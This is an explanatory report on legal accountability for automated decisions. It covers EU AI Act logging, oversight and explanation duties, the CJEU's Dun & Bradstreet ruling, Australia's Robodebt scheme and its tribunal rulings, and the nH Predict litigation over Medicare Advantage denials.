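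Technical standards are supposed to fill in the detail. Once the EU has published a reference to a European standard in its Official Journal, a developer that follows the standard is presumed to comply with the corresponding part of the Act. The main international text is ISO/IEC 24970, *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging*. Its summary describes common capabilities, requirements and an information model for logging events, for use alongside a risk management system.

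In June, Smith's *Two standards, one architecture* (2026) reported that ISO/IEC 24970 had reached its final draft and that its European counterpart, prEN 18229-1, had gone out for comment. The European standards bodies plan to publish the latter on 30 May 2027 and list it as not yet harmonized, according to CEN-CENELEC's project entry, *prEN 18229-1*. The European edition of the international standard is due on 14 June 2027, according to CEN-CENELEC's *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* (2025). If both dates hold, developers of Annex III systems will have about six months to adapt their logs. Late standards were one reason for the Omnibus, so it would be unwise to count on those dates.

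### Oversight and the six-month minimum

Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, ignore or reverse it, and stop the system. The design should also help the overseer stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine. For remote biometric identification, two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it, so the log for these systems must identify them.

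Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A housing clerk who handles sixty files a day arguably lacks the support. But the Act sets no minimum time for a review, and Article 14 does not require anyone to record an override.

Articles 19 and 26 require the developer and the deployer to each keep the logs under their control for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Other EU or national law, particularly data protection law, may set a different period. The developer must keep the technical documentation for ten years after the system goes on the market. The logs showing how the system handled a particular applicant can therefore be deleted more than nine years before the documentation of how it works.

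Deployers have to keep only the logs "under their control". If the tool runs on the developer's servers, the agency may have no logs of its own. Before any applicant complains, the agency should settle in the contract how it can obtain logs from the developer, and how quickly.

### Suspension and incident reports

Deployers must monitor high-risk systems in use. If the housing agency has reason to think that its tool endangers fundamental rights even when clerks follow the instructions, Article 26 requires it to suspend the tool. It must also inform the developer and the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the rules, without undue delay. The clerk's report of three severance cases in a week could start this process, but only if it reaches a manager who can switch the tool off. The Act places the duty on the agency as a whole and leaves it to decide how a clerk's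 report gets to that manager.

Article 72 requires the developer to collect and analyze data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime, including data from deployers where relevant. If the agency counts the clerks' overrides and the reversals on appeal, those counts would be obvious data to send. The developer must also write a monitoring plan. The EU had intended to impose a standard template, but the Omnibus replaced it with guidance and a voluntary template, due by 2 September 2027.

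Article 73 requires a formal report of a "serious incident". The term covers a failure that leads, directly or indirectly, to death or serious harm to health, serious damage to property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights. One misclassified severance payment would probably not qualify, but several hundred wrongful refusals concentrated in one ethnic group might well, because they could breach discrimination law.

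According to the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 73 Reporting of Serious Incidents*, the developer must report a serious incident as soon as it establishes that the system caused the incident, or that this is reasonably likely, and no later than 15 days after the developer or, where applicable, the deployer learns of it. The Art of Service's *EU AI Act EUAI-Art.73* gives shorter limits of ten days after a death and two days for a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure. One aim, according to the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025), is an early warning system that lets authorities spot harmful patterns.

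Reports normally go to the authority in the country where the incident occurred. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* adds that, under the draft guidance, the developer should use the deployer's business location if the exact place is unknown. The Omnibus sends some reports to the European Commission's AI Office instead, chiefly where one company built both the system and the general-purpose model behind it. (Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have separate incident duties.)

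After reporting an incident, the developer must investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action. It must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. This rule preserves the system for investigators, but it does not stop an agency from routinely deleting its own logs.

### A complaint after the log has gone

The Act also requires the agency to tell applicants that it uses a high-risk system to help decide their claims. Article 86 gives an adversely affected person a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86 Right to Explanation of Individual Decision-Making* places the duty to explain on the deployer. The right applies only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful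 to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* lists exceptions for safety components in critical infrastructure, restrictions in other EU or national law, and cases where other EU law already provides the right.

Article 86 sets no deadline for requesting an explanation, but the logs may be gone after six months. Suppose the housing agency starts using a newly developed tool on 10 January 2028, so the grace period does not apply. On 1 March it refuses a woman's claim. The letter says that her income is too high, and she accepts this. The agency deletes each log entry after six months, so it deletes hers on 1 September. In October a debt adviser reads the letter, notices that the "income" was severance pay, and helps her to complain. Her complaint and request for an explanation arrive on 16 October, 45 days after the deletion.

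| What the reviewer needs to know | Where the evidence was | Available on 16 October? |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the payments were severance pay | Her payslips and her former employer | Yes |
| Why the clerk refused | Case file | Only "income above limit" |
| How the tool generally works | Developer's technical documentation | Yes |
| Her score and the payments that raised it | System log | No |
| The version of the tool that scored her | System log | No |
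| Which other applicants suffered the same error | System log | Only for decisions since mid-April |

The agency can still pay her, but it cannot confidently explain how the tool contributed to the refusal. It can still search for similar cases since mid-April, but the automatic deletion destroys another day's evidence every day until someone stops it.

The Act requires logs to be kept for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, with a minimum of six months. Meeting only that minimum is a weak defense if the agency's own rules allow complaints for a year. With a one-year limit for complaints and three months to decide them, fifteen months would be a more reasonable starting point. The agency could also suspend deletion for any claim under challenge, but in this case the log was deleted before anyone knew about the challenge.

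### The privacy case for deletion

Keeping logs for fifteen months would mean storing more personal data, mostly about people who never complain. Suppose the agency receives 40,000 claims a year, and about 200 complaints arrive more than six months after a decision. It would hold roughly 20,000 entries at any time if it kept logs for six months, and 50,000 if it kept them for fifteen. The agency would then keep the payroll and tax details of 30,000 more people, mainly to help the few hundred who complain late.

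The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, gives this objection legal force. It requires organizations to limit personal data to what their purposes need, and to keep it in identifiable form no longer than necessary. A larger store of logs does more damage if it leaks, and other departments may find new uses for it. It also contains a minute-by-minute record of how each clerk works. The AI Omnibus confirms that data protection law applies to personal data processed under the Act. Under the Omnibus, a developer that uses sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to detect bias must delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first.

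This argument is strong against keeping every input for years, but much weaker against keeping a short record of each decision. The agency could keep a restricted-access record in the case file of the score, the tool's version, the few payments that mattered and the clerk's reasons, and delete the rest of the log. That record would have been enough to explain why the woman was refused. It would be less useful for discovering an error nobody thought to look for, because the relevant input might have been deleted.

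The GDPR also provides for cases where deletion would hurt the person it is meant to protect. An organization may refuse to erase data it needs for a legal claim, and a person may ask the organization to keep data she needs for a claim of her own. The woman could have used that right before 1 September if she had known there was anything to dispute. The Omnibus similarly lets the AI Office order companies to retain data and documents, but only for systems that the Office itself supervises.

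When a tool is built on another company's language model, that company may delete its records much sooner. In 2025, OpenAI's standard practice for business customers using its API was to keep inputs and outputs for up to 30 days to monitor abuse, unless the law required longer. Approved customers could arrange for it to store nothing. Such terms help protect the privacy of the customers' clients, and they need not break the six-month rule, because the duty falls on the developer and deployer of the high-risk system for the logs they control. But an agency that relied on the model company's copy would have lost part of its evidence after a month.

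Courts can override such terms. In May 2025 a federal court in New York, hearing the *New York Times*'s copyright case against OpenAI, ordered the company to preserve chat outputs it would otherwise have deleted. OpenAI objected that this violated its users' privacy. The obligation to keep new outputs ended that September, but for several months people who had deleted their chats could not be sure the chats were gone.

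### What counts as an explanation

A complete log does not automatically give the person affected by a decision an explanation, as the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22, shows. A mobile phone company refused a €10-a-month contract to a woman, whom the judgment calls CK, because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found that she was not creditworthy enough. When CK asked how the agency had reached that result, it gave her a score and told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". The information she received, however, suggested that her credit standing was very good.

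An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that this explanation was inadequate, and CK then tried to have the ruling enforced. The Vienna court handling the enforcement dispute asked an expert what CK should receive. The expert's list included CK's personal data, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data produced the same value. The expert also wanted Dun & Bradstreet to supply a list of scores from the six months before and after hers so that CK could check the answer.

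The Court of Justice of the European Union considered what a person needs in order to contest the decision. Under the GDPR, she can demand a concise, intelligible explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. She must be able to understand which of her data the system used and how this led to the result. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The judges suggested that the Vienna court might accept an explanation of how far different personal data would have changed the result.

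Handing over a raw log would not meet this standard, because a raw log is very close to a detailed description of every step. For the housing claim, a better answer would be: "Two payments from your former employer raised your score to 82. If the system had treated them as severance pay, your score would have been 35 and your claim would have gone to payment." To write this truthfully, the agency has to rerun the claim with the payments reclassified, using the original inputs and the same version of the tool. It therefore needs good records, even though the applicant may never see them. The agency should also explain what the clerk did, since the score alone did not cause the refusal.

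Records also protect against an explanation that is clear but wrong. The Court held that Dun & Bradstreet had to explain any difference between the result it gave CK and the profiling that actually led to the refusal. An agency with only general documentation can describe how the tool should have worked without noticing that it worked differently in a particular case.

Dun & Bradstreet had argued that trade secrets excused it from saying more. Austrian law generally denied access where disclosure would reveal a business secret, but the Court rejected that blanket rule. A company that considers information secret must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. The same procedure applies when an explanation would reveal other people's data, such as their credit scores. The housing tool's developer therefore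 could not refuse to explain further just by calling its scoring method confidential, although the applicant might have to go to an authority or a court to find out more.

The judgment concerns the GDPR's right to information about decisions based solely on automated processing. A clerk's involvement may take a case outside that right, but not always. In a 2023 ruling on the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court held that a score can itself be an automated decision if the organization receiving it draws strongly on it. Article 86 of the AI Act is broader on this point, because it covers a decision taken "on the basis of" a system's output even if a person signed the decision.

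Before the Act was adopted, an essay published by AlgoSoc, a Dutch research program, concluded that Article 86 could be useful despite its limits, even if the GDPR already contained a right to explanation. Article 86 will probably help most in cases where a clerk stands between the AI system and the person affected. The consumer organization BEUC's *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) calls for explanations that let people challenge AI decisions effectively, which is also the purpose the Court gave to the GDPR right. Courts will still have to decide how much of the *Dun & Bradstreet* reasoning applies to Article 86.

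CK won her case in Austria in October 2019, but the Court of Justice did not rule until February 2025, and the Vienna court then still had to decide what the company must tell her. An agency that deletes its logs after six months would need to preserve the relevant entries from the day a complaint arrives. Otherwise, a court hearing a case like CK's years later would have no logs to check the explanation against.

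## Robodebt and the tribunal rulings that did not stop it

Robodebt is the popular name for an Australian government scheme that began in 2015 and used automated data matching to recover supposed overpayments of welfare benefits. A public inquiry, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, concluded in July 2023 that the scheme's method was neither accurate nor lawful. Unlike the invented housing agency, which could not explain its refusal because it had deleted its logs, the Australian government had the evidence it needed. A government lawyer had questioned the method before the scheme began, and tribunal members rejected it hundreds of times, but the government kept using it until November 2019.

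Robodebt used a simple program that compared two sets of income figures under fixed rules. It did not learn from data, so it was not machine learning or AI in the usual modern sense. Nobody could blame the errors on an opaque model, because anyone who knew the rule could check its results with a calculator.

The Department of Human Services, now called Services Australia, ran the scheme, and the Department of Social Services was responsible for welfare policy and law. A later section covers the 2026 breach of Services Australia's Medicare portal.

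### How averaging created debts

Australian welfare payments depend on what a person earns each fortnight, and people with casual work have to report their earnings every fortnight. The tax office held only yearly totals. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), an investigation of six people connected with Robodebt, the scheme spread a person's yearly total evenly over the fortnights in the year. It then compared this average with what the person had reported.

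Suppose a benefit pays A$600 a fortnight. A recipient can earn A$100 a fortnight before the benefit is reduced, and each further dollar reduces it by 50 cents. A casual kitchen worker earns A$2,000 a fortnight from July to December and claims no benefit. Her work stops in January. She then claims the benefit for 13 fortnights and truthfully reports that she earned nothing.

| Step | Calculation | Result |
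|---|---|---|
| Income for the year | 13 × $2,000 | $26,000 |
| Averaged income per fortnight | $26,000 ÷ 26 | $1,000 |
| Benefit due on that income | $600 − 0.5 × ($1,000 − $100) | $150 |
| Supposed overpayment per fortnight | $600 − $150 | $450 |
| Supposed debt | 13 × $450 | $5,850 |
| Debt with the scheme's 10% "recovery fee" | $5,850 × 1.1 | $6,435 |

Averaging also fails for someone who is on the benefit all year but works uneven hours. If she earns A$2,000 in one fortnight and nothing in the next, she is due no benefit for the first and A$600 for the second. Averaging treats her as earning A$1,000 in each fortnight, which reduces her entitlement to A$150 each time, or A$300 in total. The program therefore calculates an overpayment of A$300, although she owes nothing.

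In 2014 Human Services found in its own analysis that just over 95% of debts calculated by averaging differed from the amount staff calculated by hand. The figure appears in the Attorney-General's Department's summary of the inquiry's report, which the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet released. Some of the differences may have been small, but the result gave Human Services little reason to treat an averaged figure as proof of a debt.

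Averaging can be lawful. Before Robodebt, staff used it occasionally, usually with the recipient's agreement and other evidence that their income had been steady. The scheme made this fallback routine.

### From data match to tribunal

Kyrou (2024), in *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration*, describes most of the path that a debt followed:

1. The program found a gap between the averaged income and the reported income.
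2. The department wrote to the recipient and asked for an explanation.
3. The recipient could go online and enter different figures, with evidence for them.
4. If she did not reply, or the department found her explanation unsatisfactory, it used the average and demanded repayment, often with the 10% fee.
5. It deducted money from her current benefit or required a repayment plan. It could also take her tax refund or send debt collectors.
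6. If she disputed the debt, she could ask the department for an internal review and then apply to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, an independent body that could substitute its own decision.

Under the previous system, a data match was only a reason to investigate. Compliance officers selected the files with the strongest signs of overpayment and often sought information from the recipient and the employer. Robodebt removed this work from most cases. The department stopped using its powers to get pay records from employers and left recipients to disprove its figure.

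This reversed the burden of proof at steps 2 to 4. The reviews went back to the 2010–11 tax year, so someone who got a letter in 2016 might have needed payslips from a café job six years earlier. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* adds that disadvantage, disability or distress prevented some recipients from answering at all. In a 2015 pilot with 2,600 people, about 60% did not respond to the department, far more than its planners had assumed. Under the scheme's rules, not responding led to a debt.

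By Christmas 2016 the department was sending more than 20,000 notices a week, according to LSJ's *Crude, cruel and unlawful*. The department defended the letters by saying that about 80% of those sent between July and December 2016 had ended in a debt. The error rate was higher than the 20% critics inferred from this figure, because the 80% included debts that existed only because the department had averaged someone's income.

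In early 2017 the human services minister, Alan Tudge, restored a manual step before staff could use averaging to calculate a debt. But averaging continued, and recipients still had to disprove the result. An officer who applied the rule carefully would still have reached A$5,850 for the kitchen worker.

### What happened to the internal warnings

The Royal Commission traced several warnings through the two departments. The table is based on the summary released by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet.

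| Date | Warning | Who received it | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2014 | A Social Services lawyer advised that debts based on averaging might not be consistent with the law | Social Services officials, who objected to Human Services in January 2015 | Human Services removed the word "averaging" and its synonyms from the proposal |
| 2015 | Most people in the pilot did not respond | Managers in Human Services | Staff drafted a brief for the department's secretary (its top official), but a manager stopped it |
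| 2016 and January 2017 | Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, reported that the process missed information needed to calculate debts | Her supervisor, a help desk, two directors and finally the secretary | The secretary did not engage with her concerns |
| January 2017 | The acting secretary asked whether averaging was lawful | Human Services lawyers | The secretary had the work stopped |
| 2017 | Consultants from PricewaterhouseCoopers prepared a critical report | Human Services | The department never took delivery of it |

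Taylor's case shows that a right to escalate may achieve little. She used every channel she had and reached the top of the department, but the person there with the power to act did not take up the problem.

The 2014 advice should have changed the scheme's authorization before it started. Instead, the proposal that a Cabinet committee approved on 25 March 2015 did not mention averaging and stated that the department would not change how it assessed income or calculated overpayments. The Royal Commission found that this was likely to mislead ministers who did not know the background. It also found that Scott Morrison, then social services minister and later prime minister, had seen an earlier brief stating that new legislation was needed, and allowed Cabinet to be misled by not asking why that had changed.

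In 2017 the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against federal agencies, opened an inquiry. The Royal Commission found that the two departments deceived the Ombudsman's office. Social Services handed over the 2014 advice but falsely claimed that Human Services had since changed the proposal. The Ombudsman looked for the legal problem but missed it because he depended on officials to explain their own records. In April he concluded that the scheme was operating consistently with the law, and it continued.

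The National Anti-Corruption Commission later found that two officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct, one by misleading Social Services in 2015 and the other by misleading the Ombudsman in 2017. It found that the other four people it investigated, including Morrison and the former Human Services secretary, had not engaged in corrupt conduct.

### Why the rulings did not reach the policy

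The tribunal should have been harder to ignore, since its members were independent and could set a debt aside. Between 2016 and 2022 they made 431 first-tier decisions that questioned averaging as proof of income or debt, and about 114 that accepted it, according to Kyrou. That is roughly four to one against the department. (It is not an error rate for all Robodebt claims, because people who appeal are not a random sample, a problem that returns with health insurance.)

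Terry Carney, a law professor and long-serving tribunal member, gave the clearest ruling in March 2017. He had sent the department written questions and invited it to the hearing. The department did not attend, and in its written answer it skipped two of his questions and did not consider whether averaging was lawful. Carney held that averaged tax data could not prove an overpayment or create a legal debt. The Goulburn Post reports that he also rejected the idea that recipients had to supply payslips or face a debt.

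The ruling settled one person's debt but did not bind the department in any other case, because a first-tier decision is not a precedent. First-tier hearings were private, with only the applicant present, and the tribunal did not publish the decisions, for reasons of privacy and past practice. Another recipient with an identical debt, and even the tribunal member who heard that case, might never learn of Carney's reasoning. The department's duties as a fair litigant required it to tell the tribunal about the ruling in later cases, but it did not.

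An appeal to the tribunal's second tier would usually have led to a published decision. But a recipient who had won at the first tier had no reason to appeal, so any appeal had to come from the department, which never appealed any of these rulings. In May 2018 an internal recommendation warned that a challenge would put averaging "squarely into the public arena" and might undermine the whole scheme.

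The department argued that because tribunal members disagreed, it could prefer the rulings that supported it. But the 114 favorable decisions accepted averaging in the circumstances of those particular cases. Averaging can be reasonable for someone with a steady wage, and the decisions did not establish that it was reasonable for everyone. The department's own lawyers had also reviewed the adverse rulings and found no legal error to appeal against, yet the department continued to use the method those rulings rejected.

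The law also required the secretary responsible for social security to have due regard to relevant tribunal decisions, but the Royal Commission found that nobody had told the secretary about the adverse ones. *Challenging the Machine* (Landau, Dempsey and colleagues, 2024) argues that a high rate of challenges may be a reason to redesign or even withdraw a system. But lawyers at Human Services read the rulings one at a time to decide whether to appeal, and that job did not require them to consider what 50 or 400 similar rulings meant for the scheme.

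The government's failure to learn from the tribunal's rulings affected far more people than those who appealed. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Government Response* (2023) reports 220,439 reviews of recipients before 2017 and 928,751 under the two programs that followed. About four in five reviews therefore came after the public criticism of late 2016, and most of them probably came after Carney's ruling. In the later class action, a Federal Court judge said the government could have avoided much of the hardship by either heeding the tribunal's rulings or appealing them. The Commonwealth Ombudsman now quotes that passage to federal agencies in *Learning from merits review*.

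### The end of the scheme and its cost

In September 2019 the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, advised that aspects of averaging did not comply with social security law. In November the government said it would stop claiming debts based only on averaged income, and the scheme ended in June 2020. The government cancelled all debts based wholly or partly on averaging and promised to refund what it had collected.

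The *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* puts the number of victims at more than 500,000. According to the Federal Court's 2021 judgment approving the class action settlement, the government had claimed at least A$1.76 billion in unlawful debts from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. The settlement added A$112 million to the refunds.

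Members of the class action later tried to reopen that settlement. In a statement reproduced by the blog North Coast Voices, their lawyers argued that the Royal Commission had found evidence that some senior officials knew the scheme was unlawful, and that the government had withheld this evidence during the original case. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation.

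### Which reforms Australia has adopted

The government accepted all 56 of the Royal Commission's formal recommendations, some only in principle. The tribunal reforms have gone furthest. The Administrative Review Tribunal replaced the old tribunal in October 2024. It must publish any decision that its president considers legally significant in its conclusions or significant for government policy, and it can compel an agency to attend a hearing. The president must report systemic problems to ministers and can refer an important case to a senior panel, whose guidance other members must normally consider.

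Kyrou, who was president of the old tribunal when he described these changes, was confident that together they would prevent another Robodebt. The changes address the specific obstacles that kept Carney's ruling from having a wider effect. But they still depend on enough people appealing, and on someone in the tribunal recognizing that their cases share a cause. Kyrou also acknowledged that an agency could avoid a ruling from the senior panel by settling the case on terms that favor the applicant. The president could then still alert ministers and refer the issue to the Administrative Review Council, an oversight body that the reforms revived.

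The Royal Commission also recommended that officials have a legal duty to help the Ombudsman and that the Ombudsman have direct access to agencies' records. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, the recommendations on Cabinet budget proposals and on agencies' responses to the Ombudsman have since been implemented.

The government did not fully accept other proposals, and explained why in the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's response. It accepted only in principle that an agency's lawyers should oversee its answers to the Ombudsman, because some agencies have no legal division and in other cases the lawyers may be part of the problem. It also accepted a six-year limit on recovering welfare debts only in principle, because it wanted to consider the whole debt recovery system first. It refused to repeal the exemption that keeps Cabinet documents out of freedom-of-information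 requests, saying that ministers need to argue frankly in private.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that the government consider a consistent legal framework for automated decisions. It said that where agencies automate decisions, people should have a clear path to review, websites should explain the process in plain language, and independent experts should be able to examine the business rules and algorithms. It also asked the government to consider giving a new or existing body the power to audit such systems. The wording was weak because a government can accept a recommendation to "consider" a law without passing one.

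By September 2026 there was still no such law. The government had consulted on one in 2024 and early 2025, and in July 2026 it put the Attorney-General in charge of developing a framework for federal agencies (Pollock, 2026, *Govt to develop framework regulating the use of ADM within federal agencies*). On 7 September Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, introduced her own bill. It would make transparency, human oversight and review rights mandatory, according to The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt*. The government is unlikely to support it, according to *Push for path to appeal computer determined health care* (2026), an article on Chaney's website. The Attorney-General's spokesperson said consultations were continuing so that the government's own framework would be "appropriate, effective, and durable".

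Until a general law exists, much of the scrutiny takes place when Parliament considers individual bills. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel warns drafters that Senate committees will check whether a bill automates decisions that call for discretion, or lets a program apply fixed criteria where officials should judge each case on its merits. These checks would not have caught Robodebt, because its designers told Cabinet that the calculation would not change, and the government introduced averaging without a bill to authorize it.

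## Appeals against AI-assisted health insurance denials

A patient who wins an appeal against an American health insurer gets her care paid for, but the win does not reopen the denials of patients who never appealed. Tribunal rulings against Robodebt in Australia were similarly limited, since each cancelled only one person's debt.

The best-documented dispute about an AI tool in this area concerns nH Predict, which estimates how long a patient will need to stay in a skilled nursing facility after leaving hospital. The dispute comes from Medicare Advantage, in which private insurers provide the benefits of Medicare, the US public health insurance for people aged 65 and over and some younger people with disabilities. The tool's maker, naviHealth, began working for the insurer UnitedHealthcare in July 2019 and became part of the same group, UnitedHealth, in 2020.

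Gene Lokken was 91 when he broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, according to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, an article in HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of the industry. His family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. His estate is the lead plaintiff in *Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*, a proposed class action that began in November 2023.

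### Two accounts of nH Predict

Both sides agree that the tool compares a patient with similar earlier patients, but they disagree about how naviHealth uses the result. The estates' *Class Action Complaint* (2023) alleges that UnitedHealth overrode treating physicians based on a model it knew had a 90% error rate. The plaintiffs later added that employees had to follow the tool's rigid criteria or risk being fired, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025).

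UnitedHealth denies this. In 2023 a spokesman said the tool was a guide to the care a patient might need and played no part in coverage decisions (Wisconsin Law Journal, 2025). According to UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), about 2,000 care coordinators, such as nurses and physical therapists, deal with patients and facilities. They may approve coverage but not deny it. A coordinator who cannot establish that a stay is medically necessary refers the case to one of about 122 medical directors, who are physicians. The medical director compares the patient's records with Medicare's criteria and, the company says, does not rely on nH Predict.

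According to the same document, coordinators use the tool to help set the dates on which they review whether a patient still needs the stay, though they make the final choice themselves. The tool could therefore influence whose care is denied and when, even if no physician ever sees its estimate and the company is right that only physicians deny care. Suppose the tool predicts a 17-day stay for one patient and a 30-day stay for another with much the same needs. If the coordinator schedules reviews two days before each predicted discharge, the first patient could lose coverage around day 15, while nobody would consider ending the second patient's coverage until day 28.

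Pressure on coordinators would strengthen that influence. According to InsuranceNewsNet's *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29 to hand over AI claim denial*, the health news site STAT reported that managers had set a goal of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the days the tool projected. For a projected stay of 20 days, 1% is less than five hours. If managers measured the goal as an average over many patients, a coordinator could extend some stays if she shortened others, but she could not meet the goal if the tool's estimates were generally too short and she corrected them. In Howarth's terms this would be override suppression, but nobody has yet proved in court how managers applied the goal.

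### What the court has decided

Courts have so far ruled on which claims may proceed and which records UnitedHealth must disclose, and none has found that nH Predict denied anyone care.

In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims because the Medicare Act overrides nearly all state law on Medicare Advantage plans. Two contract claims survived. UnitedHealthcare's insurance documents told members that its "Clinical Services Staff and Physicians" made decisions about their care, and the court can examine whether the company kept that promise without deciding whether any denial was medically correct.

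Patients must normally complete Medicare's appeals process before they can sue, and none of the plaintiffs had. Tunheim waived the requirement, noting that patients had to pay for care or go without it while they appealed, and that some had allegedly become sicker or died. The plaintiffs also claimed that UnitedHealth issued a new denial whenever a patient won an appeal and paid the few claims that reached the last stages, so that no case ever finished. A judge has to assume that such allegations are true at this point in a lawsuit. UnitedHealth denies that it frustrated appeals.

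UnitedHealth then asked the court to limit discovery at first to whether the tool had replaced physicians in the named plaintiffs' cases. The court refused in September 2025, according to Becker's *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*. In March 2026, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* decided what the company had to hand over.

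| Matter | UnitedHealth must disclose | It may withhold |
|---|---|---|
| The tool | How it works, its goals and expected benefits, who designed and approved it, and whether they meant it to replace physicians' decisions | Source code, data, rules and the medical guidelines behind it |
| Staff | Pay, performance evaluation and discipline of coordinators and medical directors, from November 2017 | The disciplinary records of all other naviHealth employees |
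| Individual denials | Names of the coordinators and medical directors involved in ending coverage for 300 members of the proposed class | The same names for the whole class |
| Oversight | The work and membership of its internal AI Review Board, and government investigations of AI in post-acute claims | Internal investigations of its other algorithms |
| Money | Savings it expected on post-acute care when it acquired naviHealth | General figures on revenue and profit |

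The court also ordered records from before July 2019, because they could show whether the company changed its practice when it began using the tool. It cited a 2024 US Senate investigation which found that UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for post-acute care more than doubled afterwards. The timing fits the plaintiffs' account but doesn't establish that the tool caused the increase, because the company began using naviHealth's staff, training and review procedures at the same time as its software.

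Most of what the company must disclose is what Chappidi and colleagues would class as records about the system, which are useful in a dispute over who made the decisions. Neither the plaintiffs nor their doctors could see most of these records before the lawsuit. The plaintiffs probably cannot test the tool's accuracy without its data and rules.

The court later gave UnitedHealth more time to produce them, in its *Order Granting Defendants' Unopposed Motion for Extension of Time* (2026). The parties then also disputed damages. In the *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026), the plaintiffs say that members overpaid for their insurance because the price included a claims review they did not get. On 1 September the court allowed UnitedHealth to raise the filed-rate doctrine as a defense, which generally stops customers from challenging prices a company has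 filed with its regulator. Three days later, UnitedHealth Group repeated its denials of the plaintiffs' allegations in its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026).

The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gave the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to ask for class certification and set December 2027 as the date for the case to be ready for trial. Both dates may slip, because the court's *Scheduling Order* (2026) of 1 September postponed an earlier deadline and asked for proposals on the rest. A parallel suit against Humana, another insurer that used nH Predict, is moving at a similar pace. The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Kentucky's *Scheduling Order* (2026) lets the two sides argue about certification until April 2027.

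### The appeal ladder

A patient in a nursing facility has much less time to appeal. When a plan decides to stop paying for a stay, federal rules require the facility to give the patient a Notice of Medicare Non-Coverage at least two days before coverage ends. The patient can then appeal through the following steps.

| Step | Who decides | Deadline to ask | Deadline to decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Fast-track appeal | A Quality Improvement Organization (QIO), an independent body that reviews care for Medicare | Noon on the day before coverage ends | End of the day after the QIO has the information it needs |
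| 2. Reconsideration | The same QIO | 60 days | 14 days |
| 3. Hearing | An administrative law judge, if roughly $200 or more is in dispute | 60 days | No fast-track deadline |
| 4. Further review | The Medicare Appeals Council | 60 days | No fast-track deadline |
| After step 4 | A federal court, if roughly $1,900 or more is in dispute | 60 days | None |

If the notice arrives on Monday and coverage ends on Wednesday, the family has until noon on Tuesday to appeal. The plan has to prove to the QIO that ending coverage is correct, whereas Robodebt put the burden of proof on welfare recipients. But if the QIO agrees with the plan on Thursday, the patient owes the facility for the time since coverage ended. A patient who cannot take that risk may go home before the QIO decides.

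The process differs slightly for a patient whose plan refuses to authorize a stay before it begins. She has 65 days to ask the plan to reconsider, and the plan must answer within 30 days, or 72 hours if urgent. If the plan still refuses, it must send the file to an outside reviewer without waiting for her to ask. A further appeal goes to an administrative law judge, as in step 3.

Federal rules require a physician or another health professional with suitable expertise to review a request before the plan denies it as medically unnecessary. If the patient asks the plan to reconsider, a physician who took no part in the original denial must decide. The QIO also uses clinicians. All these reviewers judge whether the patient needs the care, but none has to find out what nH Predict estimated or whether the estimate affected the timing of the denial.

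The patient may not know about the estimate. The first notice gives the date coverage ends and explains how to appeal. As UnitedHealth Group notes, a patient receives a Detailed Explanation of Non-Coverage only if she appeals, so she has to contest the decision before she learns the reasons for it. The explanation must set out the facts and coverage rules behind the decision, but Medicare's standard forms have no field for software that helped schedule the review. Once the high-risk rules of the EU's AI Act apply, an applicant for benefits there could at least ask about the tool's role under Article 86.

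### Why a high reversal rate does not reveal the error rate

Few patients appeal denials, but most who do succeed. In 2023 Medicare Advantage insurers made nearly 50 million prior authorization decisions and denied 3.2 million requests, according to HEALTH CARE un-covered. Patients or their doctors appealed about 12% of the denials, and insurers overturned more than 80% of those. The newsletter also cites a federal investigation that found plans reversed about 95% of the skilled nursing denials that patients appealed, and 97% where naviHealth had handled the request.

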